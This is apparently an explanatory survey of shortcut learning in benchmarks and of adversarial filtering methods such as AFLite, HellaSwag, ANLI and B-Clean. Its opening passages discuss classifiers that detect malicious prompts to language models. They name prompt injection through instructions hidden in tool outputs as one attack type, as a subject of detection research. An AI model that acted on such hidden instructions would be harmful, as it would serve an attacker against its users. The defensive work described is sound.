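A classifier using activations from Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in the usual evaluation, where AUC is the chance that it ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

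One likely cause is that eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the dataset reveals the label. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Dataset recognition can't be the full explanation, because Fomin still found a 12.5-point gap on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Some of the gap may also come from attacks that are new to the classifier. Leaving a dataset out of training removes its artefacts, but it can also remove the only examples of a particular attack, such as instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The test therefore gives a good estimate of how a detector will do on unfamiliar data, but a less precise measure of how much it relies on shortcuts.

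### Altered reasoning questions for current models

Models have improved greatly since BERT, and some alterations no longer reduce their accuracy. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on CLADDER, a program that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely.

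On newly generated questions, GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% and GPT-5.5, allowed to reason before answering, scored 94.7%. GPT-5.5 scored between 94.1% and 95.2% on four older versions of the test. One version replaces the nouns with nonsense words, another uses causes that defy common sense, a third keeps the direction of effects consistent within each story, and the fourth reverses that direction. A model that relied on plausible-sounding stories would have done much worse on some of these.

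Clarke and colleagues nevertheless think the models use shortcuts. A model can answer many questions about the effect of a treatment by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". This rule still works after all four rewrites. A random forest, a simple model that combines many decision trees, scored 86.8% using surface features like these.

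They also tested five leading models on questions with information deleted. Removing the background conditions, the description of what influences what, or both lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which should have made nearly all the questions unanswerable, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. A few questions don't need the probabilities. The answer to a "collider bias" question, for instance, depends only on whether it is phrased with "affect" or "not affect". But these make up 4% of the set and could add only about 2 points.

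As with Srikanth and Rudinger's inference models, a model that guesses well without the numbers may still use them when it has them, and accuracy did fall substantially when the numbers were deleted. The deletions show that the questions contain other cues the models can use, but not how much of the 94.7% depends on those cues.

The results on another benchmark, CounterBench, are puzzling. Every OpenAI model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would give (50%), but the random forest trained on CLADDER's surface features scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take the models' scores as evidence that their success on CLADDER doesn't transfer. Yet the surface cues evidently do transfer, so the language models can't be relying on the same combination of cues as the random forest. It is also odd that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do equally badly. The instruction to answer in one word or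 a problem with the labels could explain the low scores, and there are no human scores to help rule this out.

### Attribution maps

All of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. An attribution map instead scores how much each part of the input contributed to the model's answer, and is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. If the map for "horse" highlights a photographer's tag in the corner, the model is probably using the tag.

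Inspecting thousands of heatmaps one at a time is impractical. Steinmann and colleagues describe how Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped similar heatmaps automatically and showed the groups to a person. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 horse pictures have a photographer's tag in the corner. An average of all the heatmaps would mostly highlight horses, but the 100 that highlight the corner would form a separate group. After work on image classifiers revealed models that used photographers' tags, researchers also found Clever Hans behaviour in anomaly detection, where models often learn what normal data look like without labels.

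Heatmaps work best for cues that are confined to one part of the image and look out of place to a person. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not which property of that region the model uses. In Geirhos and colleagues' example of stars and moons, a heatmap could highlight the star whether the network counts white pixels or recognises shapes. Traces of JPEG compression are spread over the whole picture and are mostly invisible, so someone who did not already suspect them would have little chance of noticing them in a heatmap.

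Steinmann and colleagues note that most of these methods still need a person to decide whether a highlighted feature is spurious. The methods also depend on the shortcut showing up in an explanation, an assumption researchers rarely state. Some automated tests don't require anyone to spot a cue by eye. One removes bands of spatial frequency from the images, from coarse outlines to fine grain, and ranks the bands by how much the network's loss changes. It then checks whether the network can still classify images using only the top-ranked 5% of frequencies.

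### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as email formatting. Fomin trained a malicious-prompt classifier on these features and looked for those whose usefulness depended on a single dataset.

A feature's retention is the smallest share of its weight in the full classifier that remains when any one dataset is left out. If the weight falls from 2.0 to as low as 0.06, retention is 3%. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. Moving the cutoff from 30% to 70% raises the share for Llama from 14% to 56%.

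Six of Llama's 14 shortcut features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones. Anyone who checked only their activation rates would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack. They looked suspicious only after Fomin retrained the classifier without particular datasets.

However, deleting all 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin thinks other features carry the same information, and doesn't claim that the 14 cause the gap between the two evaluations. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, which suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps detect attacks.

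## How does adversarial filtering remove shortcuts from a dataset?

Adversarial filtering can remove some shortcuts that nobody has identified. Designers who know that "not" gives away the answers can rebalance that word, but most benchmarks also contain unknown cues. In adversarial filtering, the designers choose a model, called the adversary model, and remove or replace whatever is easy for it, on the assumption that easy answers usually come from artefacts. Some versions keep each question and replace its wrong options, while others delete whole items.

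### Replacing wrong endings in SWAG

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one, a woman on a stage takes a seat at a piano, and the right ending is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". Most of the right endings are the video's real next caption. To avoid the habits of human writers, the researchers had a language model write the wrong endings, 1,023 for each question. Since machine-written text has habits too, they then filtered the endings:

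1. Assign nine of the wrong endings to each question.
2. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train the adversary on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, find wrong endings that the adversary scores below the real one. Replace two of these per question with unused endings that it finds more convincing.
5. Repeat with a new split until the adversary's accuracy stops falling.

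For example, if the adversary scores the real ending 0.7 and a wrong ending 0.2, the wrong ending is too easy to rule out, and any unused ending that scores above 0.2 can replace it.

The adversary combined four small networks that used stylistic features such as sentence length and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowdworkers then checked the surviving endings and threw out any that were gibberish or better than the real one. On the finished four-option questions, people scored 88% and the best model scored 59.2%.

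Some cues survived, since a model given only the endings still scored about 43%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artefacts probably remained because the adversary had used only stylistic features, and they suggested filtering again as models improved.

### How BERT solved SWAG

BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG, close to the human score. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how by training and testing BERT on altered versions of the questions. It scored 86.7% on the full questions, 74.8% on the endings alone, and 60.4% on the endings with their words shuffled. Shuffled words hardly describe an event, so much of BERT's success must have come from differences in vocabulary between human and machine text.

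Adversarial filtering depends on the generator as well as the adversary. When researchers filtered SWAG's generated endings again with BERT as the adversary, BERT's accuracy still levelled off at about 75%. With endings from GPT, a better language model, it fell below 30%. Filtering can only choose among the endings the generator produces, and too few of SWAG's were hard for BERT to distinguish from real ones.

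HellaSwag therefore uses GPT as the generator and BERT as the adversary, and adds how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% on one-sentence WikiHow endings, 40% on two-sentence ones and 50% on three-sentence ones, because longer text gives a generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. But people need some of those mistakes to find the right answer, so the researchers settled on two sentences for WikiHow. On the much shorter video captions, people initially chose the right ending only 60% of the time. Several rounds of replacing wrong endings that workers found realistic raised this to 94%.

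On the finished set of 70,000 questions, BERT scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. Models not used in the filtering also did badly. The best model from the original SWAG paper fell from 59% to 33%, so the filter had done more than target weaknesses specific to BERT. But Balepur and colleagues' options-only tests of later models showed that the endings still contained information BERT had missed.

### Deleting whole items with AFLite

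Replacing wrong options requires a large supply of alternatives. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) deletes items instead of rewriting them, so it needs only a labelled dataset. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019), and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues worked out the theory behind it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020).

The theory starts from a quantity called representation bias. Let *S* be a set of items, each converted by a pretrained model into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding. Hold out a random part *T*, train a simple classifier on the rest and measure its accuracy on *T*. The representation bias is the expected value of this held-out accuracy:

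*R*(*S*) = E[accuracy on *T* of a classifier trained on *S* without *T*]

The goal is to find the subset with the lowest *R* among those with at least *n* items. Searching all subsets is infeasible, and calculating *R* exactly for even one subset means averaging over exponentially many choices of *T*.

Le Bras and colleagues make the problem manageable by rewriting *R* as a sum over items. The accuracy on *T* is itself an average over the items in *T*. If every *T* has the same size, each item has the same chance of being in it, so averaging over the choices of *T* is equivalent to averaging over items:

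*R*(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) × Σ *p*(*i*)

Here |*S*| is the number of items, and *p*(*i*) is item *i*'s predictability score, the probability that a classifier trained without the item gets its label right. The items with the highest scores contribute most to the bias, so AFLite removes those first:

1. Train a model on a small part of the dataset (a tenth of it for SNLI), use it to compute embeddings for the rest, and set that part aside.
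2. Split the remaining items at random, train a linear classifier on one part and record its predictions on the other. Do this many times, typically 64.
3. Score each item by the share of its held-out predictions that were right.
4. Remove the *k* items with the highest scores, but only those that score at least a threshold, usually 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining items. Stop when fewer than *k* items reach the threshold or when the dataset is down to *n* items.

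Take a toy dataset of four items, with ten held-out trials for each, a threshold of 0.75 and *k* = 1:

| Item | Right in round 1 | Right in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 of 10 | (removed) |
| B | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| D | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Estimated *R* | 0.675 | 0.533 |

AFLite removes item A after the first round. Item B is also above the threshold, but in this example AFLite removes only one item per round. If B was easy because it shared a cue with A, the new classifiers have fewer examples to learn that cue from, and B's score might fall to 0.6. No item would then reach the 0.75 threshold, so the loop would stop and B would stay. D would also stay, since the classifiers got it right in only 4 of 10 trials. Removing every item above the threshold in one pass would have deleted B unnecessarily.

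Le Bras and colleagues tested adversarial filtering on synthetic data with a known artefact. They arranged points in concentric rings, which a linear classifier can't separate, and gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed their class. In one of these datasets, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 74.3% to 52.4%, about chance. The accuracy of a model that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 89.9% to 82.5%, so most of the real task was still solvable.

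### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande after models had reached about 90% on variants of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written puzzles about pronouns. In one puzzle, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Puzzles come in such pairs, called twins, so that a model can't get the answer from the shared words alone.

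Crowdworkers wrote WinoGrande's questions in nearly identical pairs, and 53,000 questions passed the checks. The researchers used 6,000 of them to prepare the embeddings, and AFLite cut the other 47,000 to 12,282. One removed pair describes a monkey that loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. "Them" refers to the balls in the first version and the blocks in the second. A model can solve both by matching "exciting" with the positive word "loves" and "dull" with the negative word "ignores". Counting individual words would miss this pattern, since "exciting" alone doesn't reveal the answer.

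Sakaguchi and colleagues compared filters by measuring how far apart the embeddings of the two answer classes were. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random removal, 2.42 after a filter based on word associations and 0.12 after AFLite. However, the comparison favours AFLite because AFLite used the same embeddings to choose which items to delete.

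RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test set, compared with 94.0% for people. It had trained on about 41,000 questions, most of which AFLite had removed from the benchmark. When it trained only on the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept, it did no better than guessing, but it scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered collection. AFLite's design partly explains this difference, since it deletes items whose labels a classifier can learn to predict from the other items.

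Filtering also removed one question from many of the twin pairs. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives the share as slightly more than half. Without its twin, a question is no longer protected against word cues. The same paper reports that a later system, UNICORN, reached 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% when given a few examples.

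### Filtering SNLI and ImageNet

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to widely used datasets. When they filtered SNLI using RoBERTa embeddings, 92,000 of the 550,000 training items remained.

| Accuracy on SNLI | Original | Random 92,000 training items | Filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

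The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's 30-point drop, because training on a random subset of the same size lowered its score by only about 4 points. But human scores also fell, by 10 points, so the filter must have removed some items that were simply easy or kept a larger share of disputed ones. The repeated rounds made the dataset harder, since RoBERTa scored 72.1% after a single pass that removed the same number of items. A weaker adversary also left the dataset easier, and RoBERTa scored 78.9% when an older model supplied the embeddings.

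The items AFLite removed also look different from those it kept. It removed a pair in which the premise is that a dog is catching a treat and the hypothesis, that the cat is not, contains two of SNLI's known cues for contradiction. It kept a pair that requires recognising people throwing tomatoes at each other as a food fight.

Le Bras and colleagues tested whether the deleted items had taught RoBERTa a shortcut, since low scores on filtered items don't prove it. They trained RoBERTa on a larger filtered set of 182,000 items and tested it on HANS, where word overlap misleads the model. The table gives accuracy on the cases where the overlap rules are wrong, averaged over five runs.

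| HANS rule | Trained on all 550,000 | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| Subsequence | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| Constituent | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |

This is better evidence than the drop in SNLI scores, because the full training set contains much more data and still gave worse results. The filtered model still used the shortcut to some extent, though. It scored 46.3% on the subsequence cases, slightly below the roughly 50% that guessing would give. The constituent result varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. On two other sets of inference tests, the filtered and full training sets gave similar results.

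Filtering was less effective at improving training on images. EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, scored 84.4% on ImageNet after training on the full dataset, 78.8% after training on a random 40% of it, and 63.5% after training on a filtered 40%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, it scored 10.4% after training on the filtered data and 8.5% after training on the random subset. It scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, so the benefit of removing easy items did not make up for losing 60% of the data.

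### Blind models as filters

Designers of benchmarks meant to test vision can filter out questions that models answer correctly without seeing the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) gives the example "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?", which can be answered from the text alone. To build the MMStar benchmark, the researchers pooled 22,401 questions from six benchmarks and gave their text to eight language models. They kept the 11,607 questions that no more than two models answered correctly, and chose 1,500 of these by hand. The 22 language models they tested on MMStar scored at most 26.4% without the images, compared with 24.6% for guessing.

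This rule also discards many questions that do need the picture, because if eight models guess independently on a question with four options, there is a 32% chance that at least three will be right. This loss is acceptable when there are more than 20,000 questions to choose from.

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied a more lenient rule to MMMU, the set of university-level questions. They had four language models each attempt every question ten times without the image, and dropped a question if at least three models were right in more than half of their attempts. This rule would rarely remove a question because of lucky guesses, but it keeps a question that only two of the models can answer without the image, even if those two are always right.

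MMMU-Pro then increased the number of options per question from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote new wrong options and another model filtered them. People then reviewed them, which left 1,730 questions. GPT-4o's own score, with the images, fell from 64.7% with four options to 54.0% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses explain about half of this drop. Guessing scores 24.9% on the four-option version and 12.8% on the new one, where some questions have fewer than ten options. If GPT-4o knew 53% of the answers and guessed the rest, its score would fall from about 65% to 59% (0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128). The rest of the drop could come from more tempting wrong options or from the loss of old cues. The new options may also have added cues, since Chandak and colleagues' fine-tuned model did well on MMMU-Pro using only the options.

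Yue and colleagues report that models scored 16.8 to 26.9 points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU, and conclude that MMMU-Pro limits shortcuts and guessing. But half of the MMMU-Pro score comes from a version that shows the whole question as a screenshot or photograph, which is harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts or guessing.

### Iterative Bias Pruning and VSI-Bench-Debiased

The filters for MMStar and MMMU-Pro can miss questions that a blind model could learn to answer from patterns in the benchmark. Brown and colleagues developed Iterative Bias Pruning to catch these questions. It follows AFLite's loop, but ranks questions by their bias scores from the Test-set Stress-Test. It removes the highest-scoring questions in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch.

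They also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, a reduced version of their video benchmark, which they made with handwritten filters for each type of question rather than with Iterative Bias Pruning. One filter, for example, removed questions about objects close to the average size for their category. Together, the filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

They tested the result on LLaVA-Video-7B, fine-tuned on questions from the same templates. Its blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The difference between the two scores shows how much the model gains from seeing the video:

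| How questions were removed | Share removed | Gain from the video |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None removed | 0% | 12.4 points |
| At random | 54% | 12.4 points |
| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 points |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 points |

The random-removal control shows that which questions are removed matters, not just how many. The effect varies by model, however. Of seven models, only the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video and Cambrian-S, which had the highest blind scores before filtering, showed a large increase in the gain from the video. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, that gain shrank by half a point. The hand-written filters also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and Brown and colleagues released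 the filtered version as a separate benchmark.

The choice of adversary also affects which questions are removed. Brown and colleagues compared a fine-tuned language model with a random forest that used hand-crafted features. Each removed 200 questions, but only about a tenth of the questions removed by one were also removed by the other.

### Writing new items against a model

People can also act as the adversary. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a passage and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked that the label was right.

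After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new items and started again with new passages. In the first round, 18.3% of the workers' hypotheses produced a confirmed error from BERT. In the next two rounds, which used a group of RoBERTa models, the rates were 8.1% and 8.6%. A different model from the group answered each time so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

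The test sets of the resulting benchmark, ANLI, contain only examples that a model was confirmed to have got wrong. BERT's score of 0% on the first round's test set is therefore guaranteed by how the set was built and doesn't measure its general ability. After training on all three rounds and older inference data, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three test sets, where guessing gives 33%.

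Writers' habits can still show up in items like these, so Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test sets. Before training on ANLI, RoBERTa scored 31.4% on these writers' items and 31.1% on the whole test set. After training, it scored 49.7% and 53.7%. Since the reserved writers' items were no harder for RoBERTa initially, the gap suggests that it had learned some habits of the writers in its training data. Based on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's noun-deletion tests, those habits seem to be weaker cues than the ones in MultiNLI.

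## Does a filtered benchmark measure ability better?

The way filtering works almost guarantees lower scores, so a lower score can't show that a benchmark tests the skill better. A good filter would remove the items that models answer through shortcuts and keep the ones that need the skill. Real filters also remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons, and some of the items they keep are hard only because the label is disputed or wrong.

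### What one model's filter catches

A Ukrainian law exam provides evidence both for and against filtering. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the answer options for 11,990 four-option questions from the official test for would-be appeal judges, in eight random orders. Ovcharov removed a question if Haiku picked the right option at least five times out of eight. Random guessing would lead to the removal of only 2.7% of questions, but the rule removed about a third.

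Haiku and most other models could exploit a flaw in the removed questions. On a sample of 200, eleven of the twelve other models chose the right option 52% to 79% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 25% for guessing.

But the 8,128 remaining questions were clean only for the weaker models. Without the question, Haiku now scored 20.4% and most other models scored about as well as guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%. These two may have been recognising correct law. For example, one question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which doesn't match the civil code. Spotting this takes legal knowledge, so whether it counts as a shortcut depends on what the exam is said to test. Ovcharov also checked whether the models had memorised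 the published exam, and found no sign that memorisation explained their scores.

Ovcharov then replaced the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov calls the new set just as exploitable, since a model could avoid whichever option looks right. That seems too strong, because a model that rejected its first choice and guessed among the other three would score only about 28%.

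A different question format avoided the problem. In LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, the four-option questions list several statements, and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% when given only the options and 80.8% when also given the questions.

### Rankings that depend on the adversary

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, so a filter should not favour some models over others. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested AFLite for this bias. AFLite repeatedly deletes the items that simple classifiers easily get right. They filtered the test items of four language datasets (MNLI, SNLI, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA), using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and scored all 18 models on every filtered version.

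Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder items. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which adversary was used.

Some of this instability is noise. With strong adversaries, all the scores on MNLI and SNLI fell between roughly 35% and 45%. If 18 models are spread evenly over ten points, neighbours are 0.6 points apart, while the standard error of a 40% score on 1,000 items is about 1.5 points. Phang and colleagues similarly suggest that when only difficult items remain, models score close to chance and their order becomes more random. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

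When the adversary and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose, so noise doesn't explain the extra penalty for related models. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same penalty when people wrote the items. On the second and third rounds of ANLI, most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa, the model the writers had tried to fool, scored markedly worse.

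Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with several different adversaries could reduce the penalty for any one model, although it would take more resources. They also recommend against using the adversary's own score to judge how hard a filtered benchmark is.

### Difficult items and disputed items

AFLite also kept items that people disagreed about. Five crowdworkers had labelled each of the MNLI and SNLI test items. They mostly agreed on the items that AFLite deleted in its first round but agreed less on those it kept, and agreement fell further as the adversary got stronger.

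Suppose three workers label an item "neutral" and two label it "entailment". The official label is "neutral", so a model that answers "entailment" gets no credit even though two of the five workers chose that answer. If a filter keeps many such items, differences between models' scores partly reflect how often each model matches the majority label on disputed items.

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the disputed items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They argue that such items can still be useful if researchers change the scoring, for example by asking a model to predict how people's answers will split, such as 60% "neutral" and 40% "entailment". Using more adversaries would not help, because every adversary they tried favoured disputed items.

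Samuel Bowman, one of the paper's co-authors, had already made a broader objection with George Dahl in *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021). They argued that test sets built to defeat current models guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities researchers want to measure. For example, if the adversary handles negation well, the filter may delete most items that involve negation. A later model could then handle negation badly and lose few points.

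The best argument for filtering is that some of the deleted items teach shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues found that RoBERTa relied less on word overlap when trained on filtered SNLI items than when trained on the full dataset. But this result is about training data, and a filter that improves what a model learns can still produce a test set that covers the skill badly.

### Too little balancing, or too much

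Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that designers can remove every spurious correlation without also removing the meaning. They use a toy training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
| --- | --- |
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word appears in one positive and one negative phrase, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But a model can memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will misjudge "not very good". To prevent this, designers would have to balance pairs of words too, by adding examples where the same pair appears with the opposite sentiment. The same argument applies to groups of three words, then four, and so on. Once designers have balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, nothing in the data distinguishes positive from negative, and no model can learn the task from it.

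Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a dataset could be free of artefacts and still keep enough meaning, and whether any filter could produce such a dataset. They suggest giving items more context instead, and letting models decline to answer when the context is insufficient.

They concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise. Their dilemma matters more for training data than for test data, because a test set doesn't have to teach the task. In Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments, for example, the warrants alone reveal nothing about the right answer, yet someone who understands the arguments can still choose correctly. Mirroring cancels the cues and keeps every argument. Filtering is riskier because, with a capable adversary, it also deletes items that the adversary solved by understanding them.

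### An audit of HellaSwag

HellaSwag, whose wrong endings were filtered against BERT in 2019, shows how a filtered benchmark can age. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 validation questions, and compared a sample of the model's judgements with those of human annotators.

| Problem | Share of questions |
| --- | --- |
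| Language errors in the prompt | 30.9% |
| Language errors in the right ending | 24.1% |
| Language errors in the wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Implausible wrong endings | 85.1% |
| More than one right ending | 8.0% |

The prompts came from existing video captions and how-to articles, so filtering didn't cause the errors in them. The implausible endings are partly intentional, since the builders wanted endings that people would find absurd. But an ending should be absurd only given the prompt. One of the wrong endings recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl", which a model can rule out without reading the prompt.

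Chizhov and colleagues then tested ten models without the prompts. On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same, and all ten models answered the same 18% of the questions correctly. The unchanged predictions included many wrong answers, which makes it less likely that the models had simply memorised the benchmark. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the prompt isn't decisive for most questions and that HellaSwag is a weak measure of common sense.

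The 68% figure probably overstates the problem, because a model that picks the same ending with and without the prompt may have better grounds for its choice with the prompt. The prompts also clearly improved accuracy. The published breakdown implies that Qwen 2.5 32B scored 84% with them and 62% without. Chizhov and colleagues accept that HellaSwag still provides some useful information about models, mixed with a lot that has little to do with common sense.

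In the same check on WinoGrande, which AFLite had filtered, Gemma 3 12B scored 58.9% on the full questions and 49.8% without the prompts, about what guessing between two options would give. The low score without prompts is probably due more to WinoGrande's format than to its filter, since a single-word option reveals very little.

The first version of the audit came with GoldenSwag, a corrected subset of HellaSwag. According to the 2026 revision, deleting the faulty questions would remove most of the ones based on video captions. That would leave mostly how-to instructions from WikiHow, which are too narrow a sample to measure a model's common sense well.

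### B-Clean and lucky guesses

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter filter for image benchmarks, called B-Clean. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without the images. B-Clean then removes each question that at least one model got right, and the models answer the rest with the images. The table shows three models' scores before and after cleaning.

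| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 1,042 | 77.0% | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 2,000 | 74.3% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 1,730 | 75.3% | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

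B-Clean would remove many questions even if the text contained no clues to the answers. With five options, a random guess is wrong 80% of the time. Three models guessing independently would all be wrong on 0.8³ = 51.2% of the questions, so B-Clean would remove the other 48.8% by chance.

Asadi and colleagues describe both the medical and microscope questions as having five options, but some MicroVQA questions have four. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, shows examples with four options and gives the score for random guessing as 22.0%. If every question has four or five options, about 60% have five, and lucky guesses alone would remove about 52% of the questions.

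Without the images, the models still did better than guessing on MicroVQA, so the text must have helped them. But they often got different questions right. GPT-5.1 got 456 right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335, a total of 1,259 correct answers across the 802 removed questions. That is 457 more correct answers than questions, so at most 457 questions were answered correctly by more than one model. B-Clean therefore removed at least 345 questions, a third of the whole benchmark, because of a correct answer from only one of the three models.

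B-Clean removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, close to the 79.0% it would have removed if the three models' successes were unrelated. Flawed questions that helped all three models would have produced more overlap and fewer removals. The successes overlapped only slightly more than unrelated ones would, which could mean that many of the right answers were lucky or that each model knew different things. There was more overlap on MedXpertQA-MM, where B-Clean removed 74.3% of the questions, compared with the 82.3% expected from unrelated successes.

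After cleaning, GPT-5.1 got only about 37 of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions right, or 15.4%. This is below both the 20% expected from guessing among five options and MicroVQA's chance rate of 22%. Random guessing would score this low about 5% of the time if chance is 20%, and about 1% of the time if it is 22%. The other two models scored close to chance.

An example from Burgess and colleagues suggests why a score could fall below chance. A model asked for the colour of the grass in a picture it can't see will say green and usually be right. The question still tests vision, because the grass might be brown. B-Clean removes the questions about green grass and keeps those about brown grass, where the sensible guess is wrong. A model that repeated all its blind answers on the cleaned benchmark would score 0%, so the usual chance level is no longer a meaningful baseline.

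Asadi and colleagues still have good reason to worry about the text in MicroVQA. Burgess and colleagues had already tried to remove its shortcuts by rewriting questions automatically. GPT-4o answered a question without the image, explained how, and then rewrote the question to block that strategy. The new version passed only if both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. Even so, seven models scored between 44% and 49% on the final benchmark without the images, only 2 to 6 points lower than with them.

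The rewriting also put GPT-4o, one of its two adversaries, at a disadvantage. GPT-4o's score with the images fell by 41% of its earlier value, compared with 35% to 38% for o1, Pixtral-Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which took no part in the rewriting. The score of Claude, the other adversary, fell by 37%, within that range.

B-Clean swapped second and third place on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that the original rankings partly reflected answers that didn't depend on the images. But the new gaps are only about ten questions on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stable score on MMMU-Pro is odd, because B-Clean had removed 858 questions that the model could answer without the images. The scores before and after cleaning may come from different test set-ups.

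Asadi and colleagues intend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and they warn against treating the scores as absolute measures. Adding a model means cleaning the benchmark again, and if ten models guessed at random among five options, their lucky guesses would remove 89% of the questions.

### How to check a filter

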